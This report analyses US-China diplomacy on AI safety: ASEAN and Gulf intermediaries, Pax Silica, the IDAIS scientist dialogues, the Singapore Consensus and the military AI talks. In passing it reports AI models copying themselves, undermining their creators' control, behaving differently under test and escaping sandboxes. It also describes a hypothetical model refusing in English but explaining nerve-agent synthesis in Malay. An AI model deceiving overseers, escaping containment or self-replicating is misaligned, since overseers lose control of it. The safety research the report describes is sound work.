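### ASEAN's safety network

Singapore's nearest partners are the other members of ASEAN, which set up an AI Safety Network during Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, describes a "dual-track approach" in which countries build up their own skills and coordinate regionally. But he told a panel in New Delhi that the effort still needed lasting institutions, technical capacity and money, according to Digital Watch.

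The network's membership could make it more useful than its resources suggest. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the WAICO agreement. Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Thailand and Timor-Leste have not publicly joined either. According to MDDI, ASEAN has no position on WAICO or Pax Silica, so the network can include countries from both camps without any of them having to change sides.

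Suppose Singapore's institute finds that a new Qwen model refuses in English to explain how to make a nerve agent but explains it in Malay. Malaysia could repeat the test and raise the problem inside WAICO, where Chinese officials would hear it from a founding member. If the flaw were in an American model, Singapore or the Philippines could take it to Washington. Either complaint would carry more weight coming from a country on good terms with the government concerned.

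However, ASEAN decides by consensus and has no regulator that could make a company fix the flaw. China and the United States are also pressing its members harder. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University, quoted in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), says the pressure is not new but that the two powers are now "much more prepared" to apply it publicly. The network will probably last longer if it sticks to testing and avoids the question of blocs.

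### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) already hosts conversations between Chinese and American experts, who met in Dubai in November 2025, and it will host the AI summit in 2028. Qatar has more experience of mediation. It hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban.

Their technology policy is much less balanced than their diplomacy. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, used to work with both Chinese and American suppliers. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it could not keep working with both. G42 began to remove Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved large exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, on condition that it meet strict security and reporting requirements.

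In January 2026 Qatar and the UAE agreed to join Pax Silica, according to Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026). When the group met in Washington in June, the UAE's delegation included G42 and the investment company MGX, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The companies that would supply computing power for any testing center in Abu Dhabi are therefore closely tied to the American side.

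Under these arrangements, a Gulf government can still invite Chinese officials to a conference, but it would find it very difficult to let Chinese engineers work on the same machines as American engineers. Dubai is therefore a plausible place to discuss how to test a frontier model, though a joint test would be hard to carry out there.

### What Pax Silica and the chip licences ask of a host

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. According to MDDI (2025), seven countries signed the non-binding founding declaration: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Stanciuc (2026) describes its aim as securing the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals. Members get access to joint investments, and the group encourages them to coordinate export controls. Semafor describes it as part of a wider American effort to get allies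 to stop working with rivals such as China.

Singapore gave a commercial reason for taking part. MDDI (2026) told parliament in January that the talks covered advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, both important industries for the country. According to *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025), the declaration also calls for "trusted" networks, including cables and data centers. American officials generally use "trusted" to exclude Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

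The group grew quickly. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists the EU, India, Kazakhstan and Norway among the members, but not Switzerland. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, put the total at 24 that month. The table shows the positions of possible hosts.

| State | Pax Silica | Further declaration of November 2026 | WAICO |
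|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Not a listed member | Did not sign | Has not signed |
| Singapore | Founding signatory | Signed | Invited, and considering it in September |
| United Arab Emirates | Member | Signed | Has not signed |
| Qatar | Member | Signed | Has not signed |
| Norway | Member | Did not sign | Has not signed |
| Kazakhstan | Member | Did not sign | Signed |
| Holy See | Not a listed member | Did not sign | Has not signed |

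Kazakhstan's two memberships annoyed Washington. On 23 July 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that neither the United States nor China was forcing ASEAN members to choose, according to AsiaOne's *US, China not forcing Asean to choose sides* (2026). Three weeks later, however, Reuters reported on a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of a related statement on AI. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) quotes the draft's description of signing Pax Silica as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The draft also includes the warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to Stanciuc. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the text would change.

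On 15 November ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They included Singapore, Qatar and the UAE, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and defines the "sensitive technologies" that the signatories want to protect. These include components and software, as well as knowledge whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

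That definition could cause trouble for a neutral tester, because a method for getting dangerous answers out of a model might well count as sensitive knowledge. The declaration is not binding, so Singapore could still discuss such a method with a Shanghai laboratory. But it would have to expect an American official to ask whether this was consistent with what it had signed.

Signing did little to protect Singapore. The next day, the United States announced the chip rule that requires licences for exports to Singapore. The rule also covers transfers of chips within the country, and American-owned companies are exempt only if they meet reporting requirements, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Garekar writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

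Singapore's government replied that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Teo asked for "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). To get this access, Singapore will probably have to show Washington that it knows who uses the chips. But the more it tells American officials about Chinese companies' use of computing power, the less comfortable Beijing will be confiding in it.

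The rule would not prevent the joint test of Qwen and Gemma, because each institute would run the models on its own computers. A shared laboratory would be harder to arrange, because Singapore might need American permission for new chips and Washington could object if a Chinese team used them. A sensible neutral tester would therefore share prompts and results but not computers.

Singapore also depends on the United States for models. In July a member of parliament asked how Singapore would keep its access to frontier AI after an American order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) replied that such access was helpful for specific uses, including advanced research. A neutral tester can download Chinese open-weight models at any time, but Washington can cut off its access to closed American ones. If that happened, the tester's published list of dangerous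 flaws could consist mostly of flaws in Chinese models, and Beijing would have good reason to call it unfair.

### Can a signatory remain acceptable to Beijing?

So far, Beijing has been fairly relaxed about Singapore's signatures. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong ended a four-day visit to China on 21 November, six days after the San Francisco Declaration. The two governments agreed to cooperate more closely on AI and to discuss upgrading their free trade agreement, according to *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026). The invitation for Singapore to join WAICO was also still open in September, nine months after the country signed the first Pax Silica declaration.

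China's official criticism was aimed at Washington. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the United States of turning supply chains into tools of strategic competition. The article mentions "nine other participants" without naming them and quotes, apparently with approval, an American think tank's observation that many middle powers are joining everything. The EU was treated somewhat more harshly when it joined in June. Tao quotes a Fudan University professor who warned that Europe could become more dependent on the United States and lose some of its strategic independence.

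Other cases support this. China accepted Kazakhstan's signature on the WAICO agreement a few weeks after Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica. Britain, another founding signatory, keeps up dialogue with both powers, according to Chatham House.

A state can therefore sign a non-binding American declaration and remain welcome in Beijing, at least as a trading partner and a host. For now, Washington is stricter than Beijing, and in a draft letter it objects to states belonging to both groups. Singapore would probably lose more American goodwill by joining WAICO than it has lost Chinese goodwill by joining Pax Silica.

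Beijing's tolerance may not last, because the declarations have barely tested it so far. If a working group began to trace Chinese companies' chip purchases using data from Singapore, China would have a concrete reason to stop confiding in Singapore. The Straits Times article warns that pressure to choose sides will come as specific demands, which may all arrive at once in a war. A go-between that depends on one side for its chips might then have to answer them within days.

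Switzerland has avoided this problem by staying out of both groups. That could become an advantage if Pax Silica turns into an enforcement system, but Switzerland would have to improve its testing skills to make much use of it.

### Does anyone still need a host?

In 2026 the two powers have held their official meetings in each other's countries. This has an advantage over meeting in Geneva, because the people who can commit at least one of the governments are close by.

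In 2025 American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Britain, Sweden and Spain belong to NATO, so China evidently does not insist on neutral venues, and many countries can host talks. Neutrality matters more when a third party handles information, for instance by passing on a warning or publishing a test result.

Experts need a third country to host their meetings more often than ministers do. American laboratories may not want their researchers to take work computers to Beijing, and Chinese scientists from institutions under American restrictions may have trouble getting US visas. The Dubai meeting avoided both problems. A third country can also invite states that a two-party meeting leaves out, such as Australia after the Medicare breach.

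The best argument for keeping go-betweens ready is that good relations between the United States and China may not last. Suppose that by the spring of 2027 the tariff truce has lapsed and China has suspended the AI dialogue over an American arms sale to Taiwan. An agent built on a Chinese open-weight model then starts spreading through American hospital networks. Washington tries the incident channel, but China doesn't answer, as happened with the military line in 2023.

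A Singaporean official who knows the right people from the Cyber Dialogue and the Digital Policy Dialogue could pass on the model's name and describe what it is doing. Chinese engineers might recognize the behavior and send back a way to stop it. Beijing could help without publicly ending its protest.

Passing a message through Singapore would take hours, which is too slow for an emergency that lasts minutes. Washington might also refuse to let a third country know which hospitals were vulnerable, although the message could leave that out. The larger obstacle is that neither dialogue seems to have been set up for emergencies. Singapore would need named contacts in both capitals who answer at night, and both governments would have to agree in advance on what it may pass on. Singapore could propose these arrangements now, while the two governments are still talking, and test them with a harmless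 message.

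## What do meetings of scientists achieve?

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on far more about AI safety than their governments have. Since 2023 they have listed abilities that no AI system should have, drawn up two joint research agendas and reviewed the evidence on AI risks together. Their meetings probably shaped some of China's domestic safety work. There is very little sign that the meetings have changed US policy, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted the limits the scientists proposed.

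### How ideas get from a meeting to a government

Unofficial talks don't commit anyone to anything, so their effect depends on what participants do when they get home. Suppose an American researcher shows a Chinese colleague that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The colleague has known him for years, so she takes the result seriously, checks her own laboratory's model and finds the same problem. She then tells the officials who consult her about China's next safety framework, and they add a rule about disguised tests. The talks would not lead to this rule if she distrusted him, if her laboratory didn't let her check its model, or if no official asked for her opinion.

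In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend ways to run such meetings. They studied three precedents: the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics. They also used handbooks by experienced mediators and their own knowledge of AI governance. They admit that they did not search for precedents systematically, that the handbooks mostly deal with violent conflicts, and that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. Their recommendations are therefore informed advice, and nobody has tested them.

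Handbooks for these meetings mainly advise treating them as joint investigations instead of negotiations. One handbook describes a mediator who noticed that each of two groups saw its own politics as messy and the other's as orderly. Each was waiting for the other to move first, and the deadlock broke when the mediator pointed this out. American and Chinese experts could easily make the same mistake, since both governments divide responsibility for AI among agencies that foreigners struggle to tell apart.

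Guest and colleagues would usually invite people from third countries, even to a meeting mainly about the United States and China. They argue that other countries have expertise too, that a meeting of two great powers may look illegitimate to everyone else, and that a mixed group is less likely to see every topic as a contest. But of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, all except the United States, China and India were clear American allies, so inviting the best outside experts can make a meeting look tilted against China. Guest and colleagues also recommend meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, where neither side seems to be in charge and people may speak more freely.

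A meeting can also do harm. Researchers might reveal how to make models more capable. Participants might leave more impressed by AI's power than by its dangers and urge their own side to hurry. The three authors had seen this reaction several times in conversations about AI risk. People at home might accuse participants of helping an adversary or running a private foreign policy.

Guest and colleagues warn against exaggerating the danger of leaks, because a researcher who wants to share a discovery can simply publish it. But an employee could still reveal a company's secret methods by accident. They suggest banning discussion of technical specifics, avoiding the topic of military uses of AI, and inviting people with different views of the rival country. Inviting a range of views should help protect against backlash, which harmed scientists during the Cold War.

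### What Pugwash and IIASA achieved

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain. Guest and colleagues cite the historian Paul Rubinson, who credits the conferences with contributing to the treaty that partially banned nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses.

The test ban negotiations show how hard it is to measure such a contribution. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic stations to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. Within months, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a December letter to President John F. Kennedy. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

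Pugwash more plausibly influenced the treaty on missile defense. American scientists argued at these and other meetings that defenses would push the other side to build more missiles. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still thought it strange to object to a defensive weapon, but five years later his government agreed to strict limits. Historians disagree about how much the scientists mattered, because the cost of missile defenses and the prospect of an American system also gave the Soviet government reasons to accept limits.

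Pugwash scientists also faced political suspicion because of their contacts. Much of their money came from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance because it feared similar accusations. Soviet participants were closer to their government than American participants were to theirs, and the same is true of Chinese AI experts today. The historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse find that participants never lost their national loyalties, though a sense of belonging to one scientific community helped preserve some goodwill. Chinese scientists took little part, so Pugwash is a better guide to how rivals in general can talk than to how China talks with its rivals.

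Scientific bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in 1972. Austria provided a former imperial palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna, to house it. Researchers from both blocs worked there for months or years on energy, water, population and pollution. The institute's members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, so East and West Germany could both join without first settling their diplomatic disputes.

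Its clearest success was a computer model of acid rain. The model estimated how much each country's sulfur emissions damaged soils and lakes elsewhere, and how much it would cost to cut those emissions. European governments used it to negotiate different national targets in a 1994 agreement. It gave them a common set of calculations to argue about, which negotiators on AI still lack.

But that agreement came after the Cold War, and it is much harder to show that IIASA eased the conflict itself. Although the institute studied harmless subjects, the Reagan administration ended US government funding for it in the early 1980s, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union was using it to obtain Western technology. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences kept up the US membership with private money. A joint AI institute would face the same suspicion from the start, because its subject is the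 technology that Washington most wants to protect.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started it in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI laboratories, organizes the meetings. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the forum, also co-wrote the 2023 study, so IDAIS is partly a test of that study's advice.

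The table follows the organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and, for the last meeting, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Some of the signatories | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four founders; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | A large increase in safety research and a global network of institutions to do it |
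| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying; Zhipu's chief executive; ByteDance's head of research | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Former Irish president Mary Robinson; researchers from Anthropic and Zhipu; a Singaporean official | Emergency preparedness agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton; Fu; an Anthropic researcher; a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun | Red lines that others can verify, tests before and after release, models designed to be safe from the start |
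| London, 2026 | The four founders | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

At the first meeting, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research at the same rate or higher. No leading developer is known to have committed to spending that share on safety.

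The Beijing red lines are more precise. Under them, developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Laboratories can test for some of these abilities. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in laboratory tests without human help. Other abilities, such as self-improvement, are hard to define. Developers already use AI for major parts of their safety work, and it is unclear how much more they could automate before a system was improving itself.

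The Venice text adds a way to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross them, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories had earlier treated deception as a future danger, but in Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems already undermined their creators' attempts to control them.

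In London, the scientists turned their attention to people who misuse AI. They expected that within a year, non-state groups with minimal technical skill would have some hacking abilities that only states now possess. According to Tsinghua University, they also wrote that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. This agenda is less ambitious than a ban on AI self-improvement, but more promising because it better fits the governments' stated interests.

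IDAIS has followed only part of the 2023 study's advice on location. Of the five meetings, two took place in Britain, two in China and one in Italy, so none was in a country that both powers would regard as neutral. Meeting in China gave the scientists access to decision-makers. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and the organizers report that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. The organizers report no similar meeting with American officials, and IDAIS has never met in the United States.

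IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists no signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot for the first four meetings, though people from these companies may have attended without signing. A red line has little effect until the companies that could cross it accept it.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has had more success with companies, because it asked experts what to study rather than what developers should stop doing. In April 2025 its government convened specialists, who agreed on a list of research priorities. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's AI policy site.

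*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The meeting's organizers drafted the list of priorities from existing research agendas and the International AI Safety Report, and participants revised it in several rounds. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua co-wrote the paper with researchers from American universities and companies, among others.

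They also ask what rivals can safely share, and compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. Their examples are some verification methods, risk management standards, and ways to evaluate risk, none of which gives a competitor much of an advantage. But people who agree that everyone needs better tests can still disagree about who should see them.

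More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, which followed a meeting in May 2026. The steering committee had Chinese members from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea took part, as did the EU's AI Office. The published list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI, the American testing body.

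The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because the contributors concluded that preventing harm was not enough. This area covers faster repair of software flaws, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. A companion report on AI agents, which also draws on Chinese, American, Singaporean and European guidance, recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it.

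The passage on open-weight models is the most relevant to diplomacy. The contributors estimated that these models were three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and called managing their misuse a shared international interest. They want developers to filter dangerous material out of a model's training data and, before release, to retrain the model for harmful purposes to see what a criminal could do with it. Alibaba and ByteDance employees contributed to this text, but neither company has promised to do any of this.

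### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report supplies evidence and does not recommend policy. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, Britain provides its secretariat and Bengio chairs it. Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, told China Daily that the report aimed to give governments a shared evidence base because they did not agree on basic technical facts.

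Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The more than 100 experts who contributed had full control over the content. Governments therefore cannot weaken the findings, but they do not endorse them by nominating a panel member.

Zeng Yi represented China on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also lists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The United States was on the panel for the January 2025 edition but nominated nobody for this one, though American scientists, including Russell, still took part. Diplomats can quote the report to Chinese officials, but not to American ones, as a text that their own government helped to oversee.

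The International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and IDAIS are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang founded IDAIS, sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus and helped with the report. Working together so often has probably built trust among them. But a minister who reads the same warning in three documents may be getting it from the same few people, and the documents contain little about researchers who think the risks are exaggerated.

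### Did any of it reach policy?

Several ideas from these meetings later appeared in official policy. That alone is weak evidence that the meetings influenced policy, because officials read the same research and react to the same events as the scientists. The table lists the main matches alongside other possible explanations.

| Idea | Where scientists had proposed it | What governments did | Another explanation |
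|---|---|---|---|
| AI that copies itself or seeks power is a danger | Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese safety framework, September 2024 | Researchers in both countries had discussed this for years |
| States should support AI safety institutes | Venice, September 2024 | China backed CnAISDA, February 2025 | Beijing wanted a partner for foreign institutes |
| Authorities should plan for incidents and report them | Venice, September 2024 | US-China incident channel, September 2026 | AI agents had broken into real systems |
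| States should keep dangerous hacking tools from non-state groups | London, 2026 | Bessent gave the US-China dialogue this purpose in May 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed governments in April |

The case that these meetings have influence is strongest for CnAISDA, the Chinese network of safety institutions. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (AGORA, 2024), scientists meeting in Venice urged states to support AI safety institutes. The signatories included people from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, all of which helped form CnAISDA five months later. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at China's planning agency, publicly confirmed that CnAISDA had government support, according to the *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization.

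The government may have had other reasons to agree. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) thinks Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, while its priority at home remained innovation. The scientists probably provided the idea and the people, and succeeded because Beijing already wanted something similar.

Some of the safety work also has a clear link to the meetings. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early warning signs for deception, self-copying and help with biological weapons. The same week, the laboratory co-hosted IDAIS in Shanghai, and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended. Western companies had published similar frameworks earlier, so the meetings were not the only possible source, but they gave Chinese and Western researchers a chance to compare their approaches directly.

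CnAISDA has since continued the discussion in private. In July 2026 it organized an evening meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao's institute was one of the co-hosts. Weeks earlier, the signatories in London had made protecting such infrastructure a priority.

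Zhipu is a more doubtful case. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May it was the only mainland Chinese company to join the Seoul pledge. The meeting may have persuaded him, or the organizers may have invited him because he already cared about safety.

It is even harder to explain what China's leaders say. In July 2025 Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, who belongs to the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) includes a photograph of them. The official accounts mention safety in general but no specific danger. A year later, Xi made his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. Its contributors are not sure that he meant what the scientists mean, since the party also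 uses "human control" to mean preserving human judgment and power.

Xi also had Chinese advisers who could have given him the same warning. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, said publicly that July that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. He does not appear among the IDAIS signatories. The timing is at most evidence that foreign scientists reinforced a concern that some of Beijing's own experts already had.

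The incident channel is a weaker case. After Venice, the subject came up again in July 2025 at an unofficial workshop on crisis coordination in Shanghai, whose hosts included Carnegie and two Tsinghua centers. These discussions may have made the idea familiar to both sides. But no public record shows that Bessent or his staff took it from them, and the break-ins of 2026 were reason enough to suggest it. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*), but Bessent had proposed the channel three days earlier. The speech therefore shows that the scientists had an audience, but not where the proposal came from.

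Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an official dialogue matters because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Now that both leaders have given their approval, scientists could work on problems that the negotiators lack the expertise to solve. At the same event, Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test a model that can detect it is being tested, and how to build a closed environment that a model can't escape. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot have all escaped such environments, so American and Chinese engineers could both learn from the answer. The US government has given the scientists the least attention, so they should hold one of these meetings in Washington and invite CAISI's staff.

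## Is diplomacy on military AI different?

Guest and colleagues advised scientists to avoid discussing military uses of AI when they meet, and most government forums avoid the subject too. Diplomats discuss weapons in separate talks, where China is often not the main obstacle. Middle powers have written detailed drafts in these talks, and large majorities at the UN have backed them. But they have not obtained a binding rule, mainly because Russia and the United States oppose one. The clearest promises about military AI that the United States and China have both made came from meetings between their leaders, and each is about a sentence long.

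### Why civilian forums leave out weapons

The UN's Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and WAICO deal only with civilian AI. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. Armed forces do not want outside experts asking how a targeting system works, and a government that expected such questions might reject the whole forum. The General Assembly already separates the two subjects, with disarmament in its First Committee and economic development, including civilian AI, in its Second.

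States can disagree about AI governance even when weapons are left out. On 25 November 2026 the Second Committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in governing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. A model that finds flooded villages in satellite images can find tanks as well. If it misreads images taken through thin cloud, a flood agency might send boats to the wrong place and an artillery unit might shell the wrong place. Under a purely civilian reporting system, neither the agency nor the army would have a duty to warn the other.

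### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 2,000 people attended the first, in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). According to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, the United States presented its own framework there and China recommended working through the UN. Both countries still endorsed the final text.

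| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 to more than 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Sources give different country counts for the REAIM summit in The Hague. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

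None of the three texts is legally binding, and a government could endorse the Call to Action published by REAIM (2023) without changing any of its weapons. In it, governments agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI, and invited each other to write national strategies and share lessons.

The Seoul text was more specific. Its endorsers called for legal reviews of new weapons and careful management of data, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. They also called for human control over "all actions" critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording closely followed American nuclear policy from 2022, so the United States could endorse it without changing its policy.

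China did not accept it. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that 96 countries attended and that China was one of 30 that declined to endorse the text. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House had disclosed before the summit that China refused to make a similar commitment.

Spain hosted the third summit, where governments drafted the most practical of the texts. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) asks armed forces to test a system for the specific tasks it will perform, train its users, keep records that let investigators reconstruct a decision, and have a way to report incidents. It also suggests that states voluntarily hold joint exercises and consider setting up crisis-communication lines. The text lists loss of control among the risks and warns that fast progress, possibly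 as far as artificial superintelligence, may outpace testing methods. It therefore overlaps with the civilian safety debate much more than the Hague text did.

But the sentence on nuclear weapons is gone. An expert commission set up after the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, and the governments left that out as well. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

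Support fell sharply in A Coruña, where only 35 of the 85 governments present signed on the day. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports two explanations. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign anything. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to accept them.

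Both explanations are plausible. At the civilian summits, the number of signatures grew as the texts became vaguer, while at REAIM it fell as they became more specific. The change of administration in Washington probably explains the American refusal better than anything in the text, which contains little that the US military had not already promised to do.

The list of endorsers that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, which all later signed China's WAICO agreement, so the text appeals to some governments that are not aligned with the United States. According to RSIS, no country had offered to host a fourth summit by late February.

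### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

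The talks take place in a group of government experts. In November 2023 the parties allotted the group up to 20 days of meetings over two years to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). They did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty.

A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group and kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, states would not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because nobody can predict or control their effects. They would keep other autonomous weapons under human judgment and control, with limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

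The draft would probably allow an army to send out a drone for one hour to destroy radar trucks in an empty five-kilometer square, if an officer can recall it. It would not allow the same army to release a drone over a city for a week with instructions to attack anyone who looks like a soldier.

The answer could be different under China's definition. In working papers from 2018 and 2022, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the drone over the city would not be banned as long as someone could switch it off. The laws of war would still apply to it, and China has said that other autonomous weapons need human control too. But few commanders would want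 a weapon they could not stop, so the Chinese ban would cover hardly anything an army is likely to buy.

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties then had to decide at their review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, whether to start treaty negotiations based on this work.

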